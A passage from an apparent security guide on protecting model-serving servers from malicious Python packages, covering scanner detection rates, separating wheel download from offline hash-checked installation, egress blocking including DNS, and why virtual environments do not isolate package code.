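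Detectors also become less effective over time. In *MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), four simple classifiers trained on malware from 2021 and 2022 found only 51–57% of the malware from 2024.

A small team would probably start with a free scanner such as GuardDog. In Toda and Mori's test, it found 85.4% of the malware and flagged 206 of 2,500 harmless packages. At that rate, a first scan of 28 packages would produce about two false alarms. Later scans need to cover only packages whose versions have changed.

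### Limit what a package's code can reach

Some malicious packages will get past these defenses, so the operator should also limit what the packages can steal. Build machines are an obvious target. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the malware searched for secrets on them.

The process that installs packages should therefore have no cloud credentials. This is awkward with a private index, which usually requires a login. Amazon's installer, for example, puts an access token into the index address it passes to pip. If pip then builds a source distribution, the build code runs as the same user and may be able to read that token.

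The operator can avoid this by separating the download from the installation. Here, approved.txt is the reviewed list with its hashes:

```
pip download --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r approved.txt -d wheels
pip install --no-index --find-links wheels --require-hashes -r approved.txt
```

The first command needs the network and perhaps a password, but it runs no package code because it accepts only wheels. The second can run in a container with no network and no secrets. Removing secrets from environment variables isn't always enough on a cloud machine, because many providers let any program on the machine request credentials from a local address. Cutting off the network during installation also blocks those requests.

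An operator can block outgoing traffic from a server that only answers requests, since such a server rarely needs to open connections of its own. Isolating the installation doesn't protect the server that later runs the packages, because malware like the agent-framework stealer that Aikido described runs every time the finished image starts. The block has to include DNS lookups, since the torchtriton program sent its stolen data that way. Blocking outgoing traffic would also have stopped the October LiteLLM backdoor from fetching new code each hour.

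Blocking outgoing traffic also helps when somebody forgets to turn off installation at load, because the server then fails to start instead of downloading packages from PyPI.

The block can't be complete for a model that calls outside services, such as one that uses LiteLLM to reach a company's language models. The operator then has to list the permitted addresses and keep the list up to date. Malicious code can still change predictions. It can also put stolen data into the server's replies if the attacker can send requests to the server.

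A small team can split the installation in about an hour. Network rules might take a few days to get right, mainly because nobody knows which connections a server needs until one fails.

### Why a virtual environment isn't a sandbox

The virtual environment that `mlflow models predict` creates for testing a model only changes where Python looks for packages. The code still runs as the same user, with access to the same files and network.

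A package in a test virtual environment can read the SSH keys in the operator's home folder. It can also write a .pth file into another virtual environment owned by the same user, and Python will run that file the next time it starts in that environment. Deleting the test environment would not remove the file.

An operator who wants to try an unfamiliar model needs a barrier that the operating system enforces. A container with no access to the home folder, no credentials and no network after installation is enough for most purposes. A virtual machine gives stronger separation, because containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A small team can set up either one in perhaps half a day and reuse it for every model it tests.
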